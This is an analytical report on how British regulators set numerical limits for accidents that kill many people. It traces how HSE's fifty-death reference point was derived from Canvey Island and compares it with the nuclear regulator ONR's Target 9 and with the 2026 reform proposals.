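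HSE gave three reasons for the fifty-death criterion. First, F-N curves had proved helpful for comparing industrial accidents with natural disasters, despite their drawbacks and "in the absence of much else". Second, the criterion was based on what society had been prepared to tolerate at Canvey, where, according to HSE, ministers had judged the improved risk just tolerable after discussion in Parliament. Third, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances had later endorsed the limit.

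### From 500 deaths to fifty

The committee had not endorsed that limit, at least not in the form HSE now stated. The 1991 line allows accidents killing fifty or more people at a frequency of 0.1/50 a year, or once in 500 years. HSE's limit for the same accidents is once in 5,000 years, ten times stricter. A site with an estimated frequency of once in 2,000 years would be well within the committee's line but at two and a half times HSE's limit.

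In the 2001 document, HSE does not mention the change, and there seems to be no published explanation elsewhere. Someone who read only that document would assume that the fifty-death figure came straight from Canvey by way of the committee.

A change of scope might explain why the limit became ten times stricter for industrial sites, but it does not explain the same change for railways. The Canvey estimates covered a cluster of plants belonging to several companies, while the 2001 criterion applies to one company's site. If ten companies shared the Canvey allowance equally, each would have a line at F = 0.01/N, which passes through fifty deaths at one in 5,000. HSE does not make this argument. For railways, the scope was much the same in 1991 and 2001. In 1991 the committee applied the full Canvey line to any major route, and in 2001 HSE counted a railway line carrying dangerous goods as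 a single activity.

Canvey, taken as one activity, would be at or over the new limit. Every accident that kills 500 people also kills at least fifty, so a place at the Canvey point has an F(50) of at least one in 5,000, and accidents that kill between 50 and 499 people would add to that. If Canvey's curve followed the committee's line, its F(50) would be ten times the 2001 limit. HSE can't justify the new limit simply by pointing to what ministers tolerated at Canvey, though it may well be a better limit than the old one.

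### What a single point leaves open

A limit on F(50) also limits the frequency of larger accidents, because F(N) never rises as N increases. If accidents killing fifty or more people may happen no more than once in 5,000 years, accidents killing 500 or 5,000 may happen no more often than that. But the limit is no stricter for larger accidents. A site whose only possible accident would kill fifty people and is expected once in 6,000 years meets the limit, and so does a site whose only possible accident is equally likely but would kill 5,000. The limit doesn't apply to accidents killing fewer than fifty people, so a site that killed 40 people every ten years would also meet it, unless it was ruled out by the limits on individual risk.

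HSE recognised that people would want to extend the reference point to other numbers of deaths, and referred readers to a discussion of techniques for doing this. But the reference number it gave is for a government guide on using scientific advice in policy making. HSE probably meant a 1998 report on societal risk by Ball and Floyd, which it had cited in the previous paragraph.

The usual method is to draw a straight line through the point on logarithmic axes. A slope of −1 gives F = 0.01/N, and a slope of −2 gives F = 0.5/N². The table shows both lines alongside the committee's.

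| Deaths (N or more) | 1991 line, 0.1/N | 2001 point, slope −1 | 2001 point, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 100 years | once in 1,000 years | once in 200 years |
| 50 | once in 500 years | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 100 | once in 1,000 years | once in 10,000 years | once in 20,000 years |
| 1,000 | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years | once in 2 million years |

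The two extensions agree only at fifty deaths. For accidents killing ten or more people, the steeper line permits five times the frequency that the shallower line does, because it rises faster as the number of deaths falls below fifty. For accidents killing 1,000 or more, it permits one-twentieth of the frequency. HSE's figure therefore gives little guidance on the largest accidents until someone chooses a slope.

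The example site from the start of this report, with possible accidents killing 10, 60 and 300 people, passes the test as HSE wrote it. Its F(50) is 0.00012, or once in 8,300 years. It also passes at every number of deaths if a line with a slope of −1 is drawn through HSE's point, since that line is F = 0.01/N, the shallower of the two used to test the site earlier. With a slope of −2, it passes at 10 deaths and narrowly at 60, where its frequency is 0.00012 and the limit is 0.00014. At 300 deaths the limit is 0.0000056, and the site's frequency of 0.00002 is 3.6 times too high. The position of the fixed point can matter as much as the slope. The steeper line in the earlier test also had a slope of −2 but started from ten deaths instead of fifty, and the site's frequency at 300 deaths was 18 times the limit.

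HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors who assess major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumes that the 2001 point is on a line with a slope of −1. HSE's risk policy unit confirmed this choice. The guidance also assumes that societal risk becomes broadly acceptable at a hundredth of the upper limit, which provides the lower boundary that the 2001 proposal lacked. In 1991, the committee had set its negligible line at a thousandth of its upper one.

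In the same guidance, HSE converted both boundaries into expected deaths, which meant deciding where each line should end. It gives the upper boundary as 75,000, evidently in deaths per million years, because adding up 0.01/N for every N from 1 to 1,000 gives 0.075 deaths a year. On the same basis, the lower boundary should be 750, but HSE gives 520, which fits a line that stops at 100 deaths. On a line with a slope of −1, each tenfold range of deaths adds roughly the same amount to the total, so extending the line keeps increasing it.

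The conversion also ignores whether many people die in the same accident, which is why fifty deaths were a separate concern. A site where accidents killed only one person at a time, once every ten years, would have 0.1 expected deaths a year and exceed the upper boundary, while the example site, at 0.017, would be well below it.

### Objections to the derivation

Whatever the slope, the height of the line depends on one precedent, Canvey. Regulators elsewhere have set very different limits for similar plants. Spouge and Skjong give the Dutch criterion for fixed installations as F = 0.001/N², for accidents killing ten or more people. At fifty deaths this allows an accident once in 2.5 million years, 500 times less often than HSE's limit. The Dutch authorities may accept a site that exceeds the criterion if they have weighed the interests thoroughly, so the difference is smaller in practice.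 It is still hard to explain so wide a gap by engineering. The two countries have made different choices about how much risk to accept, and the Canvey precedent doesn't show that Britain's choice is right.

Also, probably no one chose the Canvey level as a limit. The refineries, tanks and gas terminal were already there, and ministers were deciding whether to let them carry on once the operators had made some fairly cheap improvements. Their decision shows that they thought the remaining risk tolerable in the circumstances, including the expense of closing the plants. Calling it *just* tolerable implies that they would have refused anything much higher, and there is little evidence for that. They did reject the level of risk that HSE first found, but HSE argued then that the operators could easily reduce it. Not everyone tolerated the result, as the residents' protests and the reopened inquiry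 showed.

The estimates are a weak foundation for the limit, because it moves whenever someone revises them. When Albert Booth told MPs in 1978 that the plants could continue to operate, only the first Canvey report's figures were available. That report estimated that, after the improvements, an accident would kill more than 1,500 people once in 3,300 years. A line with a slope of −1 through that point would be about F = 0.45/N, four and a half times higher than the line the committee drew from the second report. It would allow a fifty-death accident once in 110 years. The benchmark fell this far between the two reports because the analysts revised their methods, and neither the plants nor the public's attitude to them need have changed.

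Pessimistic estimates would do less harm if assessors made the same cautious assumptions at every site, because the errors would largely cancel when sites were compared. But assessors after 2001 were not using the methods of 1981. If the Canvey figures were ten times too high, which is about the most Dunster thought anyone could argue, the actual risk there was a tenth of the stated one. A site assessed more realistically could then pass the test despite being considerably more dangerous than Canvey had been. The methods were still unsettled years later. HSE's *Societal Risk*, a briefing for a group of outside specialists, lists technical issues that HSE had to resolve before it could introduce any system for considering societal risk explicitly.

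HSE did not claim much precision for this work. In 1992 it acknowledged that the work relied on simplified measures of complicated hazards and on assumptions about what society required. It added that it saw little sign of serious challenge, except sometimes from industry over cost. In 2001 HSE treated the fifty-death figure as a guideline, like its limits on individual risk, and said that both might need adapting to public concerns or preferences.

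Having a figure is reasonable, because a regulator has to decide somehow which sites need urgent attention. Canvey was the obvious place to look for a precedent because, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, it is the subject of the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom. Treating the figure as a boundary is harder to defend. A site with an estimated frequency of once in 4,000 years counts as intolerable and one at once in 6,000 years does not, but neither the Canvey estimates nor those for a typical chemical works are accurate enough to tell the two apart.

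## Applying the fifty-death reference point to chemical sites

While HSE was settling on its reference point, it was finding out which chemical sites would fail it. The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999 cover sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances, such as refineries, chlorine stores and fuel depots. Operators of the larger ("top-tier") sites must submit a safety report in which they estimate how likely a major accident is, how far its effects would reach and how many people it could harm. From 2001 to 2004, HSE used this information to estimate societal risk around every COMAH site in the country.

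About 50 of the roughly 1,400 sites exceeded the reference point, according to *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use planning* (O'Donnell, 2009), a paper from HSE's hazardous installations directorate. HSE's seminar invitation, *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009), gives the number of sites likely to need new policies as about 55.

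### How HSE made the estimates

A full F-N curve takes a lot of work. In *QuickFN*, Fowler, Reston and colleagues (2004) needed 51 accident scenarios to draw one for a typical chlorine store and 69 for a hydrogen fluoride plant. HSE therefore developed a screening method called ARICOMAH that needs only the maximum number of people a site's worst accident could harm and the frequency of that accident. Analysts assume the rest of the curve rises from that point towards smaller accidents with a slope of −1. O'Donnell does not name the method behind the count of 50 sites, but ARICOMAH was HSE's tool for screening and ranking sites in those years.

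If the worst accident kills M people with frequency f, the assumed curve is F(N) = f × M/N. A site whose worst accident could kill at least fifty people therefore exceeds the reference point when f × M is more than 0.01. For the example site, with 300 deaths once in 50,000 years, f × M is 0.006 and F(50) is 0.00012, which happens to match the full calculation. The shortcut is less accurate for small accidents, and it gives expected deaths of 0.038 a year, more than twice the true figure of 0.017.

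Fowler and colleagues found that ARICOMAH consistently overestimated the frequency of the worst accident for releases that travel in one direction, such as clouds of toxic gas. The error grew with the number of people at risk. It mattered little for ranking sites but matters when the result is compared with a fixed limit. O'Donnell also describes the test as one of harm to fifty people, which is a wider category than death. The overestimate and the wider category would both raise the count, so some of the 50 sites may have met the reference point.

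HSE and its consultants devised QuickFN to get closer to the true curve. They found that five scenarios were enough to reproduce the high-casualty end of the curve for chlorine, and twelve for hydrogen fluoride. Below a tenth of the maximum death toll, they again extended the curve with a slope of −1. They could not shorten the list of scenarios nearly as much for a plant handling flammable gas.

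### The risk integral

ARICOMAH also produces a single score, called a risk integral. The analyst raises each accident's death toll to a power, multiplies the result by the accident's frequency, and adds up the products. With an exponent of 1, the score is the expected number of deaths. A higher exponent gives large accidents extra weight, and analysts dispute whether this is justified.

HSE does not state the exponent in its COMAH guidance, but its thresholds imply 1.4. HSE gives the upper boundary for the score as approximately 500,000. With an exponent of 1.4, the line with a slope of −1 through the reference point, stopped at 1,000 deaths, scores about 520,000 per million years. An exponent of 1.3 would give about 300,000, and 1.5 about 920,000. HSE's lower boundary of 2,000 is also consistent with 1.4, because a line a hundred times lower, stopped at 100 deaths, scores about 1,900.

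With an exponent of 1.4, one accident that kills 100 people scores 100^1.4, or about 631. A hundred accidents that each kill one person score 100 in total, so the single accident counts about 6.3 times as much.

HSE had earlier used a steeper weighting. *Numerical risk assessment and land use planning* (Carter, Hirst and colleagues, 2001) defines the risk integral as the sum of F(N) × N over the whole curve, which weights accidents roughly by the square of the number of deaths. The table shows how much each accident at the example site contributes to the total under the three weightings.

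| Accident | Exponent 1 (expected deaths) | Exponent 1.4 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 29% | 12% | 2% |
| 60 deaths | 35% | 30% | 16% |
| 300 deaths | 35% | 58% | 81% |

An operator trying to lower the score would therefore focus on the 300-death accident if HSE used an exponent of 2, but might start with any of the three accidents if HSE used expected deaths.

HSE applied the older version to planning applications, dividing the score by the area of the proposed development. Carter and colleagues give the example of 30 houses on 1.2 hectares where the risk is 1 in a million a year. At 2.5 people per house, the 75 residents contribute 1 + 2 + … + 75 = 2,850, and dividing by 1.2 gives about 2,400, just below the 2,500 that HSE treated as the threshold for a significant risk. Sixty houses on 2.4 hectares would score about 4,700, but if the developer applied for them as two estates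 of 30, each would score just below the threshold. O'Donnell lists this "salami slicing" as a drawback of any exponent above 1.

HSE later told its inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths, because research had questioned giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people. The tools continued to calculate both the weighted and unweighted figures.

### The 2007 consultation

HSE found some 50 sites above its reference point but had no agreed policy for dealing with them. Its planning advice was based on individual risk and, O'Donnell explains, took no account of the people already living around a site. A council could approve one estate after another, each acceptable on its own, until an accident that would once have killed a few people could kill hundreds. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire gave the work added impetus.

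From 2 April to 2 July 2007, HSE held a public consultation on behalf of a task group from several government departments. According to an announcement carried by Wired-Gov (2007), the acceptable level of risk is ultimately a matter for society as a whole. The government mainly proposed that operators of major hazard installations should consider societal risk when choosing safety measures, and that planning authorities should consider it when deciding what could be built nearby. HSE also asked about several ways to do this. The results are in the summary of responses to HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk around onshore non-nuclear major hazard installations*.

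| Proposal | Answers | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Use societal risk in the control of major hazard sites | 76 | 97% |
| Operators consider it when choosing safety measures | 77 | 91% |
| Share the cost of measures that offset the risk from new development | 68 | 60% |
| Planning authorities consider it in their decisions | 77 | 96% |
| Planning authorities consult HSE on development plans | 74 | 96% |
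| HSE advises on it for individual proposals | 74 | 89% |
| Include some large developments outside the existing zones | 73 | 85% |
| Present the advice differently from advice on individual risk | 66 | 60% |

These majorities are limited evidence of support, because only 94 people and organisations responded, eight of them members of the public. They were also mostly agreeing to a principle, since nobody asked them to accept a particular limit or give up a particular housing estate. Some were disappointed that the government had not offered more detail on possible solutions.

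### Industry's objections

A few respondents, mainly from industry, complained that the calculations were too imprecise because they depended on so many assumptions about equipment failures and the likelihood of accidents. HSE did not deny that its estimates were cautious. O'Donnell explains that HSE uses typical industry data and leans towards caution because planning controls stay in place for a long time, whereas an operator should aim for a best estimate using data from its own site.

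HSE also has to assume that each site holds the largest quantity of dangerous substances it has legal consent to hold, since the operator could bring in that much at any time without asking. Operators can therefore make this assumption less pessimistic by giving up consents they don't need, though O'Donnell notes that they may be reluctant to lose the flexibility.

The operators' complaint about fairness was harder to answer. They did not see why they should pay more for safety because a council had let a developer build houses beside their plant. The ALARP duty can have this effect because a safety measure saves more lives when more people live nearby, so a measure that was too expensive can become reasonably practicable. Most respondents thought that whoever increased the risk should pay, which here would mean the developer. They did not agree on how to collect the money, and their suggestions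 ranged from planning conditions to a levy on builders.

In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018), the industry consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues also report a concern in the UK chemical industry that strict criteria would put British firms at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. They warn that any criteria could keep changing with public opinion and the aftermath of accidents. The board that investigated Buncefield accepted in *Recommendations on land use* that planning and societal risk "necessarily entail political judgements", and proposed a tool to make those judgements more transparent and consistent. HSE planned to leave part of the judgement to planners. They would have to weigh its advice on risk against the jobs and other benefits a plant brings, which O'Donnell considered outside HSE's remit.

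### Trials without a new policy

After the consultation, ministers agreed that HSE should work on putting the proposals into practice. HSE set up one advisory group on technical questions and another for planning authorities, and began trials in three council areas with seven major hazard sites between them. It estimated the societal risk around each site for both the existing population and the population expected once local development plans were carried out.

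O'Donnell shows a possible scheme in which three lines divide an F-N graph into four bands, from "broadly acceptable" to "serious concern or intolerable". The scheme gives no explicit extra weight to large accidents. Another idea was to map the expected deaths per year in each 100-metre square and treat further building as inadvisable where the figure exceeded 0.01. HSE expected to finish the trials by autumn 2009 and to introduce the new system in 2010/11, if other departments agreed.

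This does not seem to have happened. In 2015, the UK Government chose to use existing planning policies to meet the aims of a new European directive on major accidents, partly to limit the burden on business. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues wrote that there was still no agreement to use societal risk in planning decisions, although in their experience it came up in some cases, such as those involving schools and hospitals.

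### Whether HSE enforces reductions in societal risk

For a site already operating beside a town, the question is whether HSE can make the operator reduce a risk that is high only because so many people share it. In its COMAH guidance, HSE told inspectors that its policy was "not to enforce risk reduction for risks which are purely societally based". It expected operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily, and perhaps to choose a safer process when the plant wore out. As an example of a large voluntary change, Carter and colleagues describe a company that spent about £16 million refurbishing a sulphur trioxide works to reduce the risk to its neighbours.

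The example site poses a purely societal risk. The average resident's risk is broadly acceptable, but the expected deaths, at 17,000 per million years, are far above the guidance's lower boundary of 520. Under the policy, HSE would not have forced the operator to act because of expected deaths alone, even though it had devised the reference point for sites like this. In the guidance, HSE called the top band of societal risk "uncomfortably high" and the corresponding band of individual risk "intolerable".

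HSE's other advice to inspectors is hard to reconcile with this policy. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers the same sites, HSE tells inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately, and to require any measure that either one shows to be reasonably practicable. HSE also indicates that an operator should be prepared to spend at least 1 and possibly 2 times the value of the lives saved when the risk is near the broadly acceptable boundary, and at least 10 times that value at the limit of tolerability. Between the two, the multiple is a matter of judgement.

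At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, removing all risk from the example site for thirty years would be worth about £840,000. The operator would have to spend up to £1.7 million if the multiple applied to that value were 2, or £8.4 million if it were 10. Enforcing the duty on societal grounds could therefore be expensive for operators.

HSE has withdrawn the document containing the statement that it does not enforce, and the web page, last updated on 30 January 2026, lists no replacement. The note requiring measures on either ground had no withdrawal notice in December 2025. An inspector who insisted on a measure for purely societal reasons would therefore have better support in HSE's published guidance than an operator who refused. However, HSE does not appear to have announced a change of policy, and inspectors may well be doing what they did before.

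Stanley and colleagues had relied on the withdrawn document's criterion line and lower boundary when proposing targets for companies. Without that line and boundary, industry again has only the single point published in 2001.

### How planning advice treats population growth

Since 1972, HSE has advised councils on building near hazardous sites. It describes the aim as managing population growth close to the sites to limit the harm from a major accident. According to CMS Law-Now's *Land use planning and preventing accident hazards* (2014), HSE tries to avoid increasing the number of people at risk, while recognising that Britain has limited land to build on.

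HSE sets a consultation distance around each site, within which the council must ask for its advice. It usually divides this area into three zones by the individual risk of receiving a "dangerous dose" of toxic gas, heat or blast, which would severely distress everyone exposed and kill about 1% of them. In the inner zone, where the risk is above 10 in a million a year, HSE advised in 2001 against almost everything except industrial buildings. In the outer zone, where the risk is between 0.3 and 1 in a million, it objected only to sensitive buildings, such as schools and hospitals, and to some very large developments. It judged proposals in the middle zone on their merits. Councils must consider the advice, but they can approve the development anyway after weighing other factors.

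HSE's advice depends on the size of the proposed development but not on the size of the existing population. If the population doubled everywhere around the example site, the three accidents would kill 20, 120 and 600 people. Individual risk would not change, and F(50) would stay at 0.00012. The site would therefore still meet the reference point, but it would be above the line F = 0.01/N at all three death tolls. HSE might not have objected to any of the new houses.

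When a company proposes a new plant near existing homes, HSE counts the people already living there. Carter and colleagues describe how HSE calculated an approximate risk integral for the whole surrounding community, and did not assess the proposal further if the score was 10,000 or less and there were no incompatible buildings nearby. A plant whose worst accident would kill 100 people once in a million years would score about 10,000. A town's existing residents could therefore count against a new chemical works, but not against a new housing estate beside an old works.

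Involving HSE in local development plans would be one way to deal with gradual growth, and 96% of those who answered the question in 2007 were in favour. But in a letter on Rotherham council's website, HSE says it is not a statutory consultee for local plans, and refers councils to its online planning tool and maps of consultation zones. Ireland's regulator, HSA, has the same problem with developments that are acceptable individually but not together. In its *Cover Note Amendments to Guidance on TLUP* (2026), HSA proposes to take account of the combined risk from adjacent developments, drawing on published methods such as HSE's scaled risk integral.

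### The search for an agreed method

Operators still have to decide how to apply the reference point in their own safety reports, and Stanley and colleagues found that companies often did this badly. Some assumed that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year was tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people was 1 in a million each, although the tolerable risk to an individual doesn't depend on how many others share it. Others confused limits for a whole site with limits for a single accident. If a site had twenty possible accidents, each expected to kill fifty people once in 5,000 years, each would appear just within the limit, but one of the twenty would be expected every 250 years on average.

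In 2020, trade associations asked HSE to clarify what it expected. The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, a joint body of industry and regulators, began work on a guideline the following year. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, by Nicholls and Neilson, HSE's head of major hazard risk assessment, outlines the plan. Operators would add up the risks from all their accidents, draw an F-N curve for the whole site, and check it against HSE's criteria before considering further safety measures. Neilson and Nicholls also point out that companies often treat HSE's 2001 document as guidance for industry, although HSE wrote it to explain its own approach to regulation.

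The forum planned to publish the guideline in the first half of 2026. In the spring, the Tank Storage Association's *TSA Insight Magazine Issue 26* (2026) described it as still "on the horizon".

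## The nuclear regulator's target for accidents killing a hundred or more

ONR judges nuclear sites by a different criterion, with a higher death toll than HSE's reference point and a much lower frequency. It is the last of nine numerical targets in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which inspectors use to assess safety cases. Target 9 covers the total frequency of accidents at a site that would kill a hundred or more people through exposure to radiation. It includes both immediate and eventual deaths, and most of them would probably be cancers among large numbers of people who had each received a very small dose. ONR gives two figures:

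- The basic safety level (BSL) is 1 in 100,000 a year.
- The basic safety objective (BSO) is 1 in 10 million a year.

To compare a site with these figures, the operator identifies every release that could kill a hundred people, estimates how often each would happen, and allows for the weather. Suppose a site has one such release, expected once in 40,000 years, and it would kill a hundred people only if the wind blew inland, which happens a quarter of the time. An accident killing a hundred people would then be expected once in 160,000 years, which is within the BSL. A second, independent accident with the same figures would bring the total to once in 80,000 years, which is over the BSL, although neither accident exceeds it alone.

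ONR chose a hundred deaths as a surrogate for a wider range of harm, because a release that killed so many people would probably also contaminate land and be expensive to clean up. When operators argue that their risk is ALARP, they must still include all the effects on society that an accident would directly cause.

### What each figure makes an inspector do

Neither figure is legally binding. An inspector who wants to force a change has to rely on the operator's legal duties, above all the ALARP duty. Under the 2014 principles, the BSLs help inspectors recognise when to seriously consider formal enforcement.

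Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, a site above the BSL does not automatically have to close. Old plants may exceed a BSL because they were designed to earlier standards or have deteriorated. The inspector then concentrates on whether further improvements are reasonably practicable. The operator may carry on only if it shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Otherwise the inspector considers shutting the plant down or restricting what it does.

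When a risk is below the BSO, inspectors need not ask for more safety. They check that the operator's arguments are valid and spend their time on larger risks elsewhere. ONR stresses that the operator must still, by law, provide a higher standard if one is reasonably practicable. An operator may also be justified in leaving the risk above the BSO if further measures would cost too much for what they achieve.

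ONR tells inspectors not to get drawn in if an operator refines its data to move an estimate from slightly over a target to slightly under it, because a small revision to an estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe. Inspectors should treat the targets as approximate and take a pessimistic view when an operator only just meets one. They should not expect a detailed calculation for every target. ONR describes Target 9 as a guide to whether a site needs more detailed analysis.

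### From the public inquiries to a count of deaths

Target 9's upper figure came from the inquiry into Hinkley Point C, which followed the Sizewell B inquiry that led to the tolerability framework. The Hinkley reactor, planned for the Somerset coast, was never built, and the station now under construction there has a different design. The inspector, Michael Barnes, reported in 1990. According to ONR, he found that an event leading to between one hundred and several hundred deaths, immediate or eventual, should not happen more often than once in 100,000 years.

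HSE used this figure, with an allowance for the weather, in the 1992 edition of its tolerability booklet. It also summarised the 1991 study of dangerous goods in transit there, so that readers could compare a nuclear station with other hazards that Britain tolerated. At a hundred deaths, the line from that study allows accidents a hundred times more often than Barnes would have, and HSE did not reconcile the two.

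Also in 1992, the nuclear inspectors, who were then part of HSE, tried to turn Barnes's finding into something they could check. Their Principle 44 limited the frequency of large releases of radioactivity. It specified quantities of two radioactive substances, and the inspectors chose these quantities by predicting how many cancer deaths a release would cause. Such a limit is practical because an engineer can estimate how much radioactivity would escape from a building without knowing the wind direction or how many people live downwind.

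The inspectors soon found that the number of deaths did not follow reliably from the size of the release. It was also unclear how to apply the principle to sites where the main danger came from other substances, for which they needed a way to work out an equivalent release. They commissioned research on both problems, but it produced no satisfactory conclusion.

When the inspectors revised the principles in 2006, they considered three replacements: counting the deaths an accident might cause, measuring how far it would force the authorities to extend the emergency planning area around the site, or combining the two. The Health Protection Agency, then the government's adviser on radiation, studied how each would work at real British sites with a range of releases. The inspectors chose to count deaths because they could not find enough technical support for a target based on emergency measures.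 They also liked the resemblance to HSE's fifty-death reference point.

This solved the second problem, since operators can estimate deaths from a release of any substance, but the link between a release and the resulting deaths remained just as uncertain. Inspectors had estimated those deaths once, when they set the quantities in Principle 44, whereas Target 9 requires every operator to estimate them in its own safety case. ONR responded in 2014 that international experts agreed sufficiently on methods, data and assumptions for operators to do this properly.

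In an annex to the 2014 principles, ONR justifies the upper figure by saying that it is consistent with Barnes's finding. The annex does not explain how Barnes arrived at once in 100,000 years, so it is better evidence of where the figure came from than of whether it is right. Target 9 is stricter than the finding because it adds up all such events at a site, whereas Barnes was concerned with a single event. Barnes also had in mind one hundred to several hundred deaths, but Target 9, like HSE's reference point, is no stricter for accidents that kill more.

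The BSO of 1 in 10 million is a hundred times lower than the BSL, the same ratio as between HSE's upper and lower limits on individual risk for members of the public. The annex does not derive the BSO separately.

### A tenfold gap with HSE's reference point

HSE's point is for fifty deaths and ONR's is for a hundred, so comparing them requires an assumption about slope. HSE assumed a slope of −1 in its guidance for inspectors of chemical sites. The table shows the criteria covered so far on a common basis, alongside the example site.

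| | Accidents killing 100 or more people |
|---|---|
| 1991 line for dangerous goods | once in 1,000 years |
| HSE's 2001 point, slope −1 | once in 10,000 years |
| HSE's 2001 point, slope −2 | once in 20,000 years |
| *Example site* | *once in 50,000 years* |
| Target 9, BSL | once in 100,000 years |
| HSE's lower boundary in its withdrawn guidance | once in 1 million years |
| Target 9, BSO | once in 10 million years |
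| Dutch criterion for fixed installations | once in 10 million years |

With a slope of −1, HSE's upper limit and lower boundary are both ten times higher than ONR's. The example chemical site passes HSE's test and could keep operating, subject to the ALARP duty. If its three accidents were releases of radioactivity, it would fail ONR's test and have to justify staying open, because its 300-death accident alone is twice as frequent as the BSL permits.

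Even with a steeper slope of −2, HSE's limit is still five times ONR's. A line through both points would need a slope of about −4.3, because the allowed frequency falls by a factor of twenty while the number of deaths only doubles. Nobody could sensibly use such a line, because at 1,000 deaths it would allow an accident only once in about two billion years. The two figures are better understood as points on separate lines for separate industries.

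In its account of Target 9, ONR mentions that HSE's criterion has a similar form but does not explain why the level differs. The reason cannot be a general belief that a death from radiation is worse than a death from chlorine, because ONR is ten times stricter only about accidents that kill many people. For someone living near a nuclear site, ONR's BSL for accidents is an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and its BSO is 1 in a million, both taken from HSE's 2001 document.

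The method of counting does not explain the gap either. HSE's criterion concerns people who die in a single event, while Target 9 also includes cancers that appear decades later. Under Target 9, a nuclear accident that killed five people at once and 95 through cancer would count as 100 deaths. Counting more deaths makes a target harder to meet, so ONR's criterion would be even stricter by comparison if both criteria counted deaths the same way.

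A better reason for the lower frequency is that a nuclear accident can do more harm besides the deaths. After a cloud of chlorine disperses, the survivors can usually go home. A release of radioactivity that would eventually kill a hundred people could leave a district uninhabitable and affect farming many miles away. If both regulators use deaths as a proxy for the whole disaster, it makes sense to set a lower frequency for the same number of deaths at a nuclear site. But neither regulator seems to have measured the difference in harm, and there is no particular reason why it should be a factor of ten.

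The history of the two figures probably matters at least as much. HSE took its figure from existing plants at Canvey Island, and ONR took its figure from an inquiry into a proposed reactor. A regulator can ask more of a design than of an ageing refinery. This explains the gap but doesn't fully justify it, because Target 9 applies to old nuclear sites as well as new ones. The nuclear inspectors had also been working to lower figures than the rest of HSE since the 1970s.

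### One allowance for each site

Target 9 applies to a whole site, however many reactors or other facilities it contains. If an operator builds three small reactors on one site, their combined frequency of accidents killing a hundred or more must be below the BSL. If the reactors are on three sites, the BSL applies to each site separately, so the country's total can be three times higher.

The national risk can be much higher than the risk from one site. If Britain had twenty nuclear sites, all exactly at the BSL, an accident killing a hundred or more people would be expected somewhere in the country once in 5,000 years. HSE allows a single chemical site the same frequency for fifty deaths. Over sixty years, roughly the working life of a modern station, the chance of at least one such nuclear accident would be about 1.2%. With all twenty sites at the BSO, it would be about 0.012%.

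A limit for each site makes sense if the danger is local, as it mostly is with chlorine or petrol. It suits nuclear sites less well, because ONR expects an accident killing a hundred or more people to have regional or national consequences. A person in the Midlands could be downwind of stations on several coasts, and a target for each site does not limit the combined risk from all of them.

For a fleet of identical reactors, adding up the frequencies gives the right total if each estimate is right. But if the analysts have overlooked a flaw in the design, every reactor has it, so the errors do not average out as they might between different designs. This may soon matter, because the government plans a fleet of small modular reactors, built largely in factories, at Wylfa in north Wales. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR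 is working towards regulating several types of reactor as fleets.

### The case for reform

The current reforms began with complaints about cost. Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading whose taskforce reported in November 2025, called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and attributed much of this to regulation. Regulators have reason to be cautious because the system punishes failure and cannot reward success. They can also excuse a poor outcome by pointing to a careful process, and neither they nor operators gain anything by keeping down the cost to society. The industry has weak incentives to challenge an expensive demand because many of its firms face little competition.

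Fingleton wrote that the taskforce did not intend to weaken nuclear safety and expected safety to improve as regulators focused on the largest risks. In the UK government's *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK*, Fingleton again argued that simpler regulation could maintain or improve safety standards.

The UK government set out its plans in March 2026 in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It described HSE's tolerability framework as well respected, but thought the nuclear industry's interpretation of it had become too cautious. Its example was ONR's lower figure of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that a site's normal operation gives someone outside it. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government argued that the low figure led regulators to impose costly upgrades with no health benefit.

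The example is weaker than it looks. By ONR's conversion, 0.02 millisieverts a year is a risk of death of about 1 in a million, which is where HSE puts the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk. ONR had therefore applied HSE's framework directly. The government also intends to keep the standard assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk in proportion to its size. On that assumption, reducing a small dose still has a small benefit. The reformers would have a better argument that the benefit is often too small to justify the cost, but the ALARP duty already allows an operator to argue this.

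To settle the matter, the government announced an independent expert panel on how the nuclear industry applies the framework. The panel is to define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" for nuclear purposes and clarify what regulators should expect below the broadly acceptable boundary. It cannot revise the framework, the legal dose limits or the assumption about small doses that underlies estimates of eventual deaths. The government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to let ONR consider national security, climate change and economic growth in its decisions.

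### The July 2026 draft

ONR published its draft on 27 July 2026. In it, Target 9 becomes Risk Indicator 9, which keeps the same two figures and still covers both immediate and eventual deaths. The BSL keeps its name, and the BSO becomes the "regulatory focus level".

ONR (2026) says in its consultation paper that the new names make it clearer that the figures show inspectors where to direct their attention and are not targets for operators, who can choose their own measures of risk. But the instruction to inspectors has also changed. Under the 2014 principles, inspectors "need not" seek further improvements below the lower figure, while in the ONR draft they "should not", provided the estimate is credible. If an inspector saw a cheap way to make a hundred-death accident less likely at a site already below 1 in 10 million a year, they could raise it under the 2014 principles but would be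 instructed not to under the draft. The operator would still have a legal duty to take the measure, but ONR has dropped the explicit reminder of this from its explanation of the lower figure.

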